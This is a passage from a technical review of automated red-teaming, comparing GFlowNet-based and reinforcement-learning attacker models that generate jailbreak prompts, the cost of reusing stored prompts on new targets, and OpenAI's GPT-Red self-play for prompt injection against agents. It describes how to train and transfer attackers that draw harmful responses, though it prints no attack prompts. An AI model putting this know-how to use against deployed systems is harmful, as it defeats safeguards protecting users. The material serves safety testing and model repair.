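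The chart covers only success rates, so it doesn't show whether the adapted attackers write equally varied prompts. Their prompts may be less varied, because fewer stored prompts will work on a target very different from the original. The original attacker's success rate fell from 85% on Gemma-2b-it to 27% on Llama-2-7b-chat. If stored prompts lose effectiveness at the same rate, about a third of them would still work. A store of 9,000 would shrink to about 3,000, and 1,000 training steps would go through it about 680 times instead of 227. The risk of memorisation is therefore higher for the targets where adaptation is most needed, unless the developer shortens the training.

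Before any training, re-scoring the stored prompts gives the developer a list of those that work on the new target, which can be used to repair it. The second stage is worth running only if the adapted attacker then writes successful prompts that aren't on that list.

### How much re-scoring costs

Adaptation skips the search. Lee and colleagues say this saves considerable computation and time, but it does so only if the developer re-scores few enough prompts. The first stage stores every prompt that the attacker samples, about 320,000 in total. Re-scoring all of them with five responses each takes 1.6 million responses and 1.6 million judge runs, as many as the search took. The developer would then avoid only generating the prompts and updating the attacker, which take little computation when the attacker is GPT-2.

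Prompts with a log-probability below the cut-off can be dropped without any calls, because they will fail the filter however the new target responds. Exact duplicates need to be scored only once.

The scoring rule allows another saving that loses nothing. A prompt's score is the geometric mean of five probabilities, and it has to exceed 0.7:

(s₁ · s₂ · s₃ · s₄ · s₅)^(1/5) > 0.7, which means s₁ · s₂ · s₃ · s₄ · s₅ > 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

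None of the five scores can be greater than 1, so their product can't rise as more responses come in. Once it drops below 0.168, the prompt can't pass. A clear refusal on the first response is usually enough to bring it below that threshold, which makes the other four responses unnecessary. If one prompt in ten could still pass after its first response, re-scoring everything takes at most 320,000 + 4 × 32,000 = 448,000 responses, or 28% of the original number.

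Re-scoring only the prompts that worked on the old target saves much more. For a store the size of the Llama-2-7b-chat one, this takes 9,021 × 5, or about 45,000 responses, less than 3% of the number generated in the search. But it misses prompts that failed on the old target and would work on the new one. A developer can estimate how many there are by testing a random sample of the rejected prompts. If 50 out of 5,000 appear to work, that suggests about 3,100 of the 311,000 rejected prompts would, enough to justify a lower cut-off. Someone should read those 50 responses first, because a judge that wrongly passes 1% of refusals would produce the same number.

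Re-scoring is also easier to speed up than a search, where each step has to wait for the previous update. The stored prompts are all known in advance, so a developer can spread them over as many machines as are available. The target can generate all its responses before the judge is loaded, which leaves more memory for large batches. These methods reduce the time re-scoring takes, but not the number of calls.

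A stored prompt that worked on several earlier targets is more likely to work on a new one than a prompt that worked on only one. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build safety tests in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They ran existing attack methods once on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and pooled the resulting prompts. Then they ranked the prompts by how many of the four models each worked on, and tried the top-ranked ones on ten other models without adapting them. Prompts picked at random from the pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, and the top-ranked ones 81.8%. The researchers describe this as doing the work of finding attacks when the test is built instead of repeating it for each model tested.

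The ranking also reduced the range of requests tested, since the top-ranked prompts covered only 77.5% of the 200 harmful requests in the original pool. Averaged across models, 66.9% of the 200 requests led to at least one success, about the same as with random selection (66.7%), even though many more of the individual prompts worked. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the best prompts for each request in turn, the overall success rate was lower, at 73.3%, but the share of requests with at least one success rose to 85.4%. A compromise between the two rules had an overall success rate of 80.3% and led to at least one success on 81.0% of requests.

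Red-teamers who reuse a store of prompts could borrow this approach. After testing a few targets, they would know which ones each prompt worked on, and could re-score the most widely successful prompts first, taking some from every category of harm. The evidence is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues used prompts from attack methods much more elaborate than generating short sentences with GPT-2, and didn't train an attacker on the prompts they selected.

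### Ten targets

The difference between the methods grows with the number of targets. The next table extends Lee and colleagues' times to ten targets, assuming each takes as long as Llama-2-7b-chat. They don't report how long re-scoring took, so the last three rows are estimates based on the assumption that it runs at the first stage's pace of about 10.7 scored responses per second.

| Approach | Hours for ten targets |
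|---|---|
| REINFORCE for each target | 1,274 |
| PPO with novelty for each target | 1,034 |
| Both stages for each target | 436 |
| One search and ten second stages, without re-scoring | 61 |
| The same, re-scoring all stored prompts on nine targets | about 436 |
| The same, rejecting prompts early | about 166 |
| The same, re-scoring only the old successes | about 72 |

Running REINFORCE ten times would take 53 days on one processor, while one search with a filtered store would take three. The saving over ten separate searches disappears if the developer re-scores every prompt in the most thorough way. No developer can reach the 61-hour minimum, and how close the real time comes to it depends almost entirely on how many prompts the developer re-scores. The estimates are probably somewhat too high, because they use the first stage's pace, which includes time spent generating prompts and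 training the attacker, and because re-scoring can use larger batches.

Targets also differ in size, which gives the developer a reason to search on a small one. Re-scoring 9,021 prompts on a 70-billion-parameter target, with five responses each, uses about as much target computation as a complete search against a 2-billion-parameter model. A complete search against the larger target would use about 35 times as much. If the target is a commercial model that charges for each response, a complete search would also cost about 35 times as much as re-scoring, because it requires about 35 times as many calls.

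A larger attacker would reduce the advantage. Llama-3.2-1B, the larger attacker Lee and colleagues tried, has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2. With the same settings, a second stage might take closer to 20 hours than 2, and ten of them would take about 200. A developer would have good reason to test whether the attacker needs all 227 passes. If a tenth as many were enough, the second stage would again take about two hours.

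### New versions and new faults

The calculation treats all new targets alike, but stored prompts may work much less often on a repaired version of an old target. After Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it to refuse the two-stage attacker's prompts, that attacker's success rate on it fell from 85.16% to 3.75%. If the stored prompts lost effectiveness in the same proportion, only about 400 of 9,000 would still work. The developer should run the stored prompts anyway, because any that work are attacks the repair missed. But those 400 would make a poor training set. A thousand training steps would repeat each one about 5,000 times, and the attacker would learn to reproduce what the old search found. The developer needs to find other weaknesses, which probably requires a new search.

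Reusing stored prompts won't reveal faults that only the new target has, unless the prompts that expose them are in the store or close to it. Suppose a company adds a language to its chatbot, or gives it access to customers' files. An English-language search against the old version never tried the new language, and a prompt asking for a customer's address would have scored nothing because the old version had no access to addresses. Re-scoring the discarded prompts might recover a few of these attacks, but not the ones the old attacker never wrote.

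Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet search tends to settle on the kinds of prompt that are easiest to find, so the gaps may be wide even between similar models.

Low scores on a new target are difficult to interpret. If few stored prompts work, the target may be well defended, or it may have different weaknesses from the one the search was run against. A short new search would help distinguish the two. Giving each of the nine later targets a tenth of a full search, or 500 steps, would add about 37 hours to the 72. The total of 109 hours is about a quarter of the time ten full searches would take. 500 steps might not be enough to find something new, especially on a target that refuses almost everything, but the developer would have some evidence that didn't depend on the old store.

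## Two later tests of the search behind the stored prompts

With likelihood training, an attacker can only learn from the prompts the search has stored, so a better search should lead to a better attacker. Two papers at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, present changes meant to improve the search. In *Active Attacks*, Yun and colleagues periodically repaired the target, which forced the attacker to look for other weaknesses. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon and colleagues changed the loss and the reward. Both teams used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters as the attacker, about twelve times the size of GPT-2.

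### Repairing the target during the search

Active Attacks takes away the rewards for attacks that the attacker has already found:

1. The attacker searches by GFlowNet fine-tuning for 1,000 steps. Prompts that score above a threshold go into a permanent store.
2. The target writes a refusal to every stored prompt, following an instruction to refuse, and then trains by likelihood on these refusals.
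3. The algorithm resets the attacker to its starting parameters and empties the replay buffer, but keeps the store.
4. The cycle repeats until the total reaches 5,000 steps, which makes five searches with four repairs between them.
5. A final attacker trains by likelihood on the prompts from all five searches.

The reward is p_ref(x) · exp(s(x)/β), where s(x) is the average judge score and β is 0.1. If a repair lowers a prompt's score from 0.9 to 0.05, its reward falls by a factor of exp(8.5), or about 4,900. Each search has to start with an empty buffer because the stored scores date from before the repair, and training on them would pull the attacker back to prompts that no longer work. MART also alternated between attack and repair, but its attacker carried over from one round to the next.

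Yun and colleagues compared this method with plain GFlowNet fine-tuning against an unchanging target. Both versions ended with likelihood training and used the same number of reward calls, so the difference in results comes from the search. The comparison doesn't show whether the repairs or the resets caused it, since five short searches might find more than a single long one even if the target stayed the same.

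The repairs add little training time. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the target, GFlowNet fine-tuning took 22 hours 34 minutes, and the repairs took another 1 hour 18 minutes, or 5.8% more. These times exclude the final likelihood training, which both versions need.

### Attacking one method's repair with another method's prompts

Yun and colleagues compared the methods as Lee and colleagues had, by repairing a separate copy of the target with each attacker's prompts and attacking it with the others'. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

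| Target | Active Attacks prompts, after a GFlowNet repair | GFlowNet prompts, after an Active Attacks repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 31.28 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.80 | 0 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 26.17 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.32 | 0.26 |

The paper's headline result is the ratio in the first row, which is over 400. This ratio is fragile because 0.07% of about 3,000 prompts is two successes, and one more success would have lowered it to about 320. The same pattern on all four targets is better evidence, although the runs differed a lot. On gemma-3-4b-it, the reported mean and standard deviation imply that the GFlowNet repair stopped practically every Active Attacks prompt in two runs and let about 79% through in the third.

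The *defence rate* is the share of attack prompts that draw no harmful response. Its average over the four targets and six attack methods was 39.59% without repair, 82.86% after repair with PPO's prompts, 91.00% with plain GFlowNet's and 99.71% with Active Attacks'. Two of the six methods, few-shot prompting and likelihood training on public prompts, hardly worked even on the unrepaired targets, which raises all four averages. The averages also include attacks by Active Attacks, which favours the repair that used its prompts. Without those attacks, the average would be 94.8% for plain GFlowNet's repair and 99.7% for Active Attacks'.

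Rates this close to 100% could result from excessive refusal. The repaired Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct resisted every prompt from all six methods in all three runs, about 18,000 in total, but a model that refused anything faintly suspicious would do the same. Yun and colleagues tested their repaired Qwen model on six general benchmarks and found little change. These benchmarks, like the similar check in the two-stage experiment, don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

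They also used prompts from the search against the small Qwen model to repair nine other models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Active Attacks prompts gave defence rates between 97.5% and 99.4%. Plain GFlowNet prompts gave rates between 56% and 99.7%, and did worse than few-shot prompts on five of the nine models. A developer could therefore save a lot of compute by searching on a small model and using the prompts to repair a large one. But the test attacks came from attackers that had also trained against the small model, so the larger models were never tested against attackers trained on them.

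### PPO with a larger attacker

With GPT-2 as the attacker, PPO with novelty rewards had found no successful attacks on Gemma-2b-it. The larger attacker did find some. These are the success rates, in per cent, on the unrepaired targets:

| Target | REINFORCE | PPO with novelty | GFlowNet, then likelihood training | Active Attacks, then likelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 90.3 | 66.1 | 90.7 | 77.4 |
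| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 99.9 | 93.3 | 98.6 | 85.6 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 78.9 | 66.7 | 98.3 | 94.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 98.0 |

PPO's standard deviation on the Qwen and Gemma targets is about 47 percentage points across three runs, which means that nearly every prompt worked in two runs and nearly none worked in the third. A developer who ran PPO only once against either target could have concluded that the target was safe.

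The successful PPO runs also seem to have found only a narrow range of prompts, despite a reward for novelty. After the GFlowNet repair of gemma-3-4b-it, PPO's prompts all failed in two runs and all worked in the third. One of the two failures is presumably the run in which PPO had found nothing to begin with. Prompts from the same run that all work or all fail together are probably very similar.

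The attacker's size may not be the only reason for PPO's improvement, because the targets and the judge also differed. The implementation matters too. On the same Qwen target, Kwon and colleagues obtained 36.75% (standard deviation under 6 points) from PPO with a novelty reward and 91.70% from plain PPO.

Active Attacks had a lower success rate than plain GFlowNet on every target. An attacker that covers more kinds of prompt should have a somewhat lower success rate, since some kinds work less reliably. Another possible cause is that the prompts Active Attacks stored were scored on five different versions of the target. A prompt that works on a repaired version usually, but not always, works on the original. Re-scoring the stored prompts on the original target before the final likelihood training would catch the exceptions.

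### Counting categories of harm

Cosine distance had not shown how narrow the plain GFlowNet and PPO attackers were, so Yun and colleagues introduced *categorical distance*. The judge assigns each prompt to one of 11 categories of harm or to a twelfth category for harmless prompts. Each prompt becomes a vector with a 1 for its category and 0 for the others, and the score is the average cosine distance between these vectors.

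For such vectors, the distance is 0 if two prompts share a category and 1 if they don't. With q_c as the share of prompts in category c, the average over pairs is close to

1 − Σ q_c²

which is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories. An attacker that only writes about privacy scores 0, however much its wording varies. One that divides its prompts evenly among six categories scores 0.83.

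One weakness of categorical distance is that it counts harmless prompts as a category. An attacker whose prompts are half about privacy and half harmless scores 0.5, the same as one whose prompts are split evenly between privacy and hate. A high categorical distance therefore means little without a high success rate. Finding many separate weaknesses within one category also doesn't raise the score.

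On this measure Active Attacks did better than the other methods while keeping a high success rate, and its example prompts covered six of the 11 categories. Its diversity rose each round and levelled off after five, so Yun and colleagues conclude that five rounds are enough. But diversity would also level off if this attacker couldn't reach the remaining categories, in which case more rounds wouldn't help but a different attacker might.

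### Comparing prompts in pairs

Kwon and colleagues left the target alone and removed the need to estimate Z, the sum of all rewards, which makes trajectory balance unstable. The ideal attacker writes every prompt with probability R(x)/Z, so for any two prompts Z cancels:

p(x₁)/p(x₂) = R(x₁)/R(x₂)

Their loss penalises departures from this equation:

L(x₁, x₂) = [log(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

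In the earlier toy case, the bracket in the trajectory balance loss was +0.41 for prompt B, which the attacker wrote too often, and −0.77 for C, which it wrote too rarely. If the estimate of Z were ten times too low, both brackets would fall by 2.3, to −1.89 and −3.07. Training would then make both prompts more probable, which is wrong for B. The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the brackets, which is 1.18 for every value of Z, so training with it still lowers the probability of B relative to C.

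The ideal attacker doesn't change, because the average loss over pairs of the attacker's own prompts is twice the variance of f(x) = log p(x) − log R(x), and that variance is zero only when p(x) is proportional to R(x). The pairs don't require more reward calls either. A batch of 12 prompts contains 66 pairs, but comparing them takes only arithmetic on numbers the algorithm already has. The loss took under a millisecond to compute in a step of about 4.4 seconds.

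Comparing prompts in pairs also lets the algorithm filter out noise. A small difference in score may be chance, so the algorithm ignores a pair unless the log-rewards differ by more than 0.5, meaning one reward is more than about 1.65 times the other. If the reward is the judge's score, B (0.8) and C (0.9) are too close to compare, but the attacker can still learn their proportions indirectly because both differ clearly from A (0.1). The filter doesn't change the ideal attacker as long as chains of the remaining comparisons connect all the prompts.

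The third change is a fluency filter, which replaces the factor p_ref(x) in the reward. The two-stage method filtered its stored prompts by total log-probability, which penalises long prompts and rare words such as names. Kwon and colleagues instead average the log-probabilities of a prompt's seven least probable tokens and cut the reward to nearly zero if the average is too low.

The table shows how many distinct kinds of successful attack the attacker found with each combination:

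| Loss | Reward with p_ref(x) | Reward with the fluency filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 14 | 67 |
| Pairwise loss | 20 | 108 |
| Pairwise loss and noise filter | not reported | 121 |

The fluency filter contributed most, multiplying the number of kinds found by about five with either loss. The pairwise loss added 40–60%, and the noise filter another 12%. Replacing log Z with the mean or median of the batch also avoids estimating Z, and with these the attacker found 106 and 110 kinds. Kwon and colleagues accept that the pairwise form is useful mainly because the noise filter needs it.

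### Unique attacks

These are counts of *unique attacks*. Kwon and colleagues draw 1,024 prompts from an attacker, keep the successful ones, group those with similar meanings using a similarity threshold of 0.7, and count each group once. Failed prompts don't increase this count, but they can increase both cosine distance and categorical distance.

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the target and included Jailbreak-R1, an 8-billion-parameter attacker that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning against several models. Kwon and colleagues used Jailbreak-R1 without further training.

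| Attacker | Success rate | Unique attacks | Successes per unique attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 2.54% | 21.00 | 1.2 |
| PPO | 91.70% | 3.00 | 313 |
| PPO with novelty | 36.75% | 4.00 | 94 |
| GFlowNet baseline | 93.75% | 17.67 | 54 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36% | 75.33 | 1.0 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% | 134.00 | 7.1 |

PPO, the GFlowNet baseline and Stable-GFlowNet had almost the same success rate, but PPO found three kinds of attack, the GFlowNet baseline found 18 and Stable-GFlowNet found 134. Few-shot prompting found more kinds than PPO or the GFlowNet baseline without any training, although over 97% of its prompts failed.

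The average cosine distance between pairs of prompts would have given a different ranking, with few-shot prompting at 0.72, Stable-GFlowNet at 0.48 and the GFlowNet baseline at 0.33. Stable-GFlowNet's average is low because many of its prompts resemble one another, even though the rest vary widely.

The number of unique attacks also depends on how they are grouped. In a test on one set of prompts from each attacker, the usual method gave 107 for Stable-GFlowNet, 78 for Jailbreak-R1 and 15 for the GFlowNet baseline. One alternative gave 88, 78 and 15 respectively, and another gave 81, 8 and 18. Under all three methods, Stable-GFlowNet's count was between four and seven times the baseline's, but it ranged from 13% above Jailbreak-R1's to ten times as high. Nearly all of Jailbreak-R1's successes were different from one another, so drawing twice as many prompts from it might bring its count close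 to Stable-GFlowNet's 134.

The gap is smaller when measured by category of harm. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks covered seven categories, compared with four for the baseline. Violent crime was the most common category for every method.

The attacks don't seem to rely on the mistakes of one safety classifier. Kwon and colleagues trained with Llama-Guard-3 and then rescored the prompts with a different classifier, ShieldGemma. Under ShieldGemma, Stable-GFlowNet's success rate was 93.6%, and it still had 107 unique attacks.

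It is unclear whether the GFlowNet baseline included likelihood training. Kwon and colleagues took the baseline from the published code of the two-stage experiment but describe only trajectory balance with a replay buffer. Neither their breakdown of training time nor the algorithm for their own method lists a likelihood stage. Most likely both attackers were trained only with the search. If so, the experiment compares two searches, and the full two-stage method might have done better than 17.67.

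### Stored prompts after a repair

Kwon and colleagues also repaired targets with each method's prompts and attacked them again. The table gives success rates, with unique attacks in brackets:

| Prompts used for the repair | GFlowNet attacks | Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.75% (17.67) | 92.55% (134.00) |
| GFlowNet | 4.69% (5.00) | 22.53% (43.33) |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.03% (0.33) | 0.75% (7.33) |

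Once a developer has repaired a target with an attacker's prompts, that attacker rarely succeeds against it. Against a target repaired this way, Stable-GFlowNet produced about eight successes in 1,024 prompts. Its stored prompts would presumably do no better, since the attacker learned from the search that produced them.

Prompts from a different and broader search are more likely to keep working after a repair. Stable-GFlowNet's success rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier level after the GFlowNet repair. If a store of 9,000 prompts lost effectiveness in the same proportion, about 2,200 would still work, compared with the 400 estimated earlier for prompts used in the repair. A developer with several stores should therefore start with those that weren't used in the repair.

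Neither result shows that a repaired target is safe, because the attackers in these tests had trained before the final repair. In Active Attacks, new attackers kept adding variety after the target had been repaired, which suggests that it still had weaknesses that the old prompts didn't reveal and that took another search to find. The Active Attacks store already contains prompts from these later searches, so it depends less on the weaknesses that the most obvious repair would remove.

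A broad search also gives a developer more to reuse on a different model. Kwon and colleagues ran their attackers on four new targets without adaptation and counted unique attacks:

| New target | Few-shot prompting | GFlowNet baseline | Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 24.3 | 3.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 29.7 | 6.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 37.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 6.0 | 90.0 |

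The GFlowNet baseline found fewer kinds of attack than few-shot prompting on every new target. Its success rate on Llama3.2-3B was 32%, compared with 15% for Stable-GFlowNet, but its successes came from about six kinds of prompt. Comparing success rates alone would have favored reusing the GFlowNet baseline, even though it found a narrower range of attacks than Stable-GFlowNet.

### Whether a better search replaces the second stage

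Lee and colleagues added likelihood training because their search produced a poor attacker on well-defended targets. Stable-GFlowNet apparently omits this training and still achieves a high success rate with many kinds of attack. One reason is that its fluency filter flattens the rewards during the search, much as likelihood training did afterwards. In the toy case, if the judge's score is the whole reward, the ideal attacker writes B, C and D with probabilities of 0.29, 0.33 and 0.35, close to the third each that likelihood training gave on the store without duplicates.

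However, the target was easy enough that plain PPO also succeeded over 90% of the time, so the experiment doesn't test the situation the second stage was designed for. Against a target that refuses almost everything, any search would have few rewards to learn from, and filtering the search's whole history might again produce a better attacker than keeping the last version.

Active Attacks uses likelihood training for a different purpose, which is to combine what five attackers discovered into one attacker. Each of the five has learned only from its own round of the search, and the last has trained only against a heavily repaired target, so the method trains a single attacker on the prompts stored from all the rounds. A more stable loss wouldn't remove the need for this step, although a developer who only wants prompts for a repair could use the stored ones directly.

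The second stage can also adapt an attacker to a new target, but this saves less when a new search is short. Stable-GFlowNet trained for 400 steps with about 64 new prompts in each, or about 25,600 prompts, and a run took 2 to 2.5 hours on four consumer graphics processors. If the search used one target response per prompt, as the paper's description of its setting suggests, it needed fewer responses than re-scoring 9,021 stored prompts five times each, which takes about 45,000. For a weakly defended target, a developer might therefore do better to search again, which could also find weaknesses that the old store doesn't contain.

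## Other ways to cut the cost: asynchronous training and reusable attackers

If a new search takes only a few hours, a developer has less reason to retrain an attacker on old prompts. Two approaches support continuing with reinforcement learning instead. One spreads the search over many machines to finish sooner. The other trains a single attacker on many goals and targets, then uses it on new ones without further training.

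### Searching and learning on separate machines

The searches described so far alternate between collecting scored prompts and updating the attacker. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) does both at the same time. Several *searchers*, each with a slightly outdated copy of the attacker, write prompts, have them scored and store the results. A *trainer* updates the attacker on batches from a shared replay buffer without waiting for new prompts. In the red-teaming experiments, both pause briefly every 10 updates while the searchers send over their prompts and receive the attacker's latest parameters.

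The trajectory balance loss permits this because, unlike the policy gradient, it needs no importance weights for prompts that an older version of the attacker wrote. An outdated searcher affects which prompts the trainer sees, but not the probability that the attacker should learn to give each one. The only formal condition is that the searchers could write any prompt.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the system on two of Lee and colleagues' red-teaming tasks. In the smaller one, GPT-2 attacked another GPT-2 trained to follow instructions. In the larger one, Llama-3.2-1B attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-Guard as the judge. The table gives their results for 1,024 prompts from each trained attacker. Processor-hours are the number of processors multiplied by the running time.

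| Attacker | Method | Processors | Hours | Processor-hours | Success rate | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary GFlowNet | 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 96.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | Asynchronous | 4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 94.5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | Asynchronous | 16 | 2.5 | 40 | 96% | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 | Asynchronous | 64 | 2.9 | 186 | 97.6% | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary GFlowNet | 1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 100% | 0.32 |
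| Llama-3.2-1B | Asynchronous, smaller buffer | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 98.1% | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Asynchronous, larger buffer | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 94.8% | 0.37 |

The asynchronous search finished up to about seven times sooner, but the Llama runs used 22% more processor time than the ordinary search, so a developer renting processors by the hour would have paid more for them. Asynchronous training mainly shortens the wait, which is valuable when a release depends on the result.

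The four-processor GPT-2 run used less processor time than the original. But it had only two searchers, which ran for 3.4 processor-hours in total and may have scored far fewer prompts. That would help explain the loss of variety. In the Llama runs, six searchers ran for about 34 processor-hours, close to the length of the whole original run, and variety did not fall.

Adding searchers raised both success and variety on the GPT-2 task, which is hard to do by changing the reward. It also slowed the runs, which Bartoldson and colleagues attribute mostly to inefficient communication with the buffer. Even with 62 searchers, the GPT-2 attacker wrote less varied prompts than the attacker from the ordinary search.

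Older training data can also reduce performance. On a task of summarising online posts, Bartoldson and colleagues varied how often the trainer chose prompts from the latest delivery. The model's summaries won 67% of comparisons when that share was 40%, 82% when it was 50%, and 80% when it was 60%. School mathematics needed much fresher data, with 95% from the latest delivery and an exchange every two updates. The red-teaming runs used 50–60%, but none of them varied that share alone. The run with the larger buffer also drew on the latest delivery less often, and its attacks were slightly more varied but succeeded less often.

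Developers now use asynchronous training well beyond GFlowNet methods, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it as increasingly common in reinforcement learning for language models. The paper adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task, by capping the weight of outdated samples. The adapted method did better than the alternatives on reasoning benchmarks. The paper reports no red-teaming results, but developers train many recent attackers with GRPO and could try the adapted method on them.

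### Adding likelihood training to a faster search

Bartoldson and colleagues left out the second stage of the two-stage method, the likelihood training after the search, although they note that it improves performance. It would probably have helped most with variety. For the same pair of Llama models, Lee and colleagues' two-stage attacker had a cosine distance of 0.833, compared with 0.32 after the search alone, but its success rate was somewhat lower. None of the asynchronous runs came near a cosine distance of 0.833.

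The two methods can be combined, because the searchers already produce the scored prompts that likelihood training needs. The developer would have to save these prompts separately, since the buffer in these experiments held at most 150,000 and discarded the oldest when full. The discarded prompts may include kinds of attack that the attacker later stopped writing.

A faster search makes likelihood training a larger share of the total time. By the earlier estimate, likelihood training for Llama-3.2-1B might take about 20 hours on one processor, or two and a half hours if spread over eight, compared with 5.7 hours for the search on eight.

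A developer who is short of time could then rerun the whole search for each new target. The extra speed doesn't help a developer who pays for each response from the target, because the searchers still have to make those calls.

### One attacker for many goals

Most of the attackers described so far are trained to elicit any harmful response from one target. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, by Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, instead trains an attacker to write an attack for a goal given in ordinary language. The aim is to let developers later give it goals that were not in its training data.

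For each goal, a large language model writes specific examples, ways of presenting the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the target's response. Combining the examples and the presentations gives 36,220 different inputs for the attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The attacker writes five attacks for each input and trains by GRPO. The reward is 1 for an attack that works, 0 for one that fails, and −0.2 for an output in the wrong format. In the most successful version, the target answers the five questions about its own responses, so training needs no separate judge model.

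The training goals included insults, threats and sexual content. The unseen goals were mostly technical, such as malicious code and references to software packages that don't exist. Padmakumar and colleagues tested each attacker on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12b-it, so at least one of the two models was new to each attacker.

| Attacker | Success on training goals | Success on unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
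| Qwen3-8B without training | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Version with the best validation results, trained against Gemma-3-12b-it | 85% | 29.35% |
| Best version trained against Qwen3-8B | – | 37.8% |

The attacker also improved on unseen goals, but by much less. The two columns aren't fully comparable, because a language model judged the training goals and pattern-matching programs judged the unseen ones. Every attacker had a success rate of zero on some unseen goals because the prepared inputs no longer matched what the program checked. But success on some others peaked after one pass through the training data and then declined, which suggests that further training overfitted the attacker to its training goals.

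Reinforcement learning did not increase variety by itself. Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied on average than those from the best trained attackers, although among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied. The researchers then added a reward for differing from the untrained model's attacks. In one configuration, this improved both variety and success on unseen goals, but performance on the training goals fell slightly. In another, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. They had compute for only one run of each configuration, so it is hard to say how often training would collapse.

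Training took about 15 hours per pass on 16 H100 processors, or roughly 720 processor-hours for the three passes that worked best on the training goals. With five attacks per input, those passes required about 543,000 target responses, a third as many as the GFlowNet search against Llama-2-7b-chat required, though both the attacks and the responses could be much longer.

On unseen goals, the untrained model needs about 4.8 attempts per success and the trained one about 3.4. Saving 1.4 calls per success would make up for those calls only after nearly 400,000 successful attacks. Training is easier to justify if it finds attacks that the untrained model almost never would, but averages over many goals don't show how many of those there are.

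Other attackers have transferred better. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a 14-billion-parameter multi-turn attacker succeeded 82–93% of the time against three targets it was not trained against. Its goals came from standard collections of harmful requests, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues chose unseen goals that such collections rarely cover. An attacker may therefore transfer well to new targets but do poorly on new kinds of fault.

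### Self-play and GPT-Red

Self-play trains the attacker and its targets together, so that each has to cope with an improving opponent. OpenAI used it for GPT-Red, which mostly looks for *prompt injections*, instructions that an outsider plants in material the target reads. Wallace and colleagues describe the following loop:

1. The system chooses a task, such as a piece of office work with files and tools, and a target to carry it out.
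2. It picks one place where the attacker may write, such as an email or a web page, and a harmful outcome for the attacker to bring about.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the target, sees what happens and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker then gets a reward of zero.
5. The target carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
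6. The attacker earns a reward if the harmful outcome occurs. The target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The second half of the target's reward is important because a target that stopped working would be safe from every attack. Similarly, the attacker is allowed to write in only one place because it could otherwise score highly by changing things that no real outsider controls.

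Wallace and colleagues also tried simpler setups. When only the attacker learned, it became good at attacking the target it trained against but worse at attacking others, and it was more likely to collapse onto a few kinds of attack. Self-play with a single target often led to collapse too. Training against many targets with different strengths helped, because no single attack worked on all of them. In an early run against nine unchanging targets, attacks found for one target often failed on the rest, so the attacker had apparently learned to adapt to each target. Active Attacks gets a similar effect by periodically repairing its one target.

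The best argument against relying on stored prompts comes from self-play. In controlled experiments, the attacker's success rate rose as it found an approach, fell as the target learned to resist it, and rose again when the attacker found another. Some of the more complex kinds of attack appeared only late in training. Prompts collected from the starting model would probably have included none of these, so likelihood training could not have taught them.

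Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the target, so the attacker wasn't just forgetting old methods as it learned new ones. Targets that trained against a learning attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust than those that faced a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker could test its drafts on them.

For the final system, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much compute as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. The targets included its most robust earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues describe the targets in general as training alongside the attacker, but don't say which of these models kept learning during the final run.

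### Results against people and new targets

The main outside test of GPT-Red used scenarios from a public competition in which people had tried to plant instructions for AI agents. In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

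Training accounts for only part of that gap. GPT-5.5 with no extra training did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack. It did considerably better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better again. In a separate experiment with a fixed attacker, refining one attack over several queries worked better than using the same number of queries on unrelated attempts. A developer could therefore get some of GPT-Red's advantage from a good general model without further training. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

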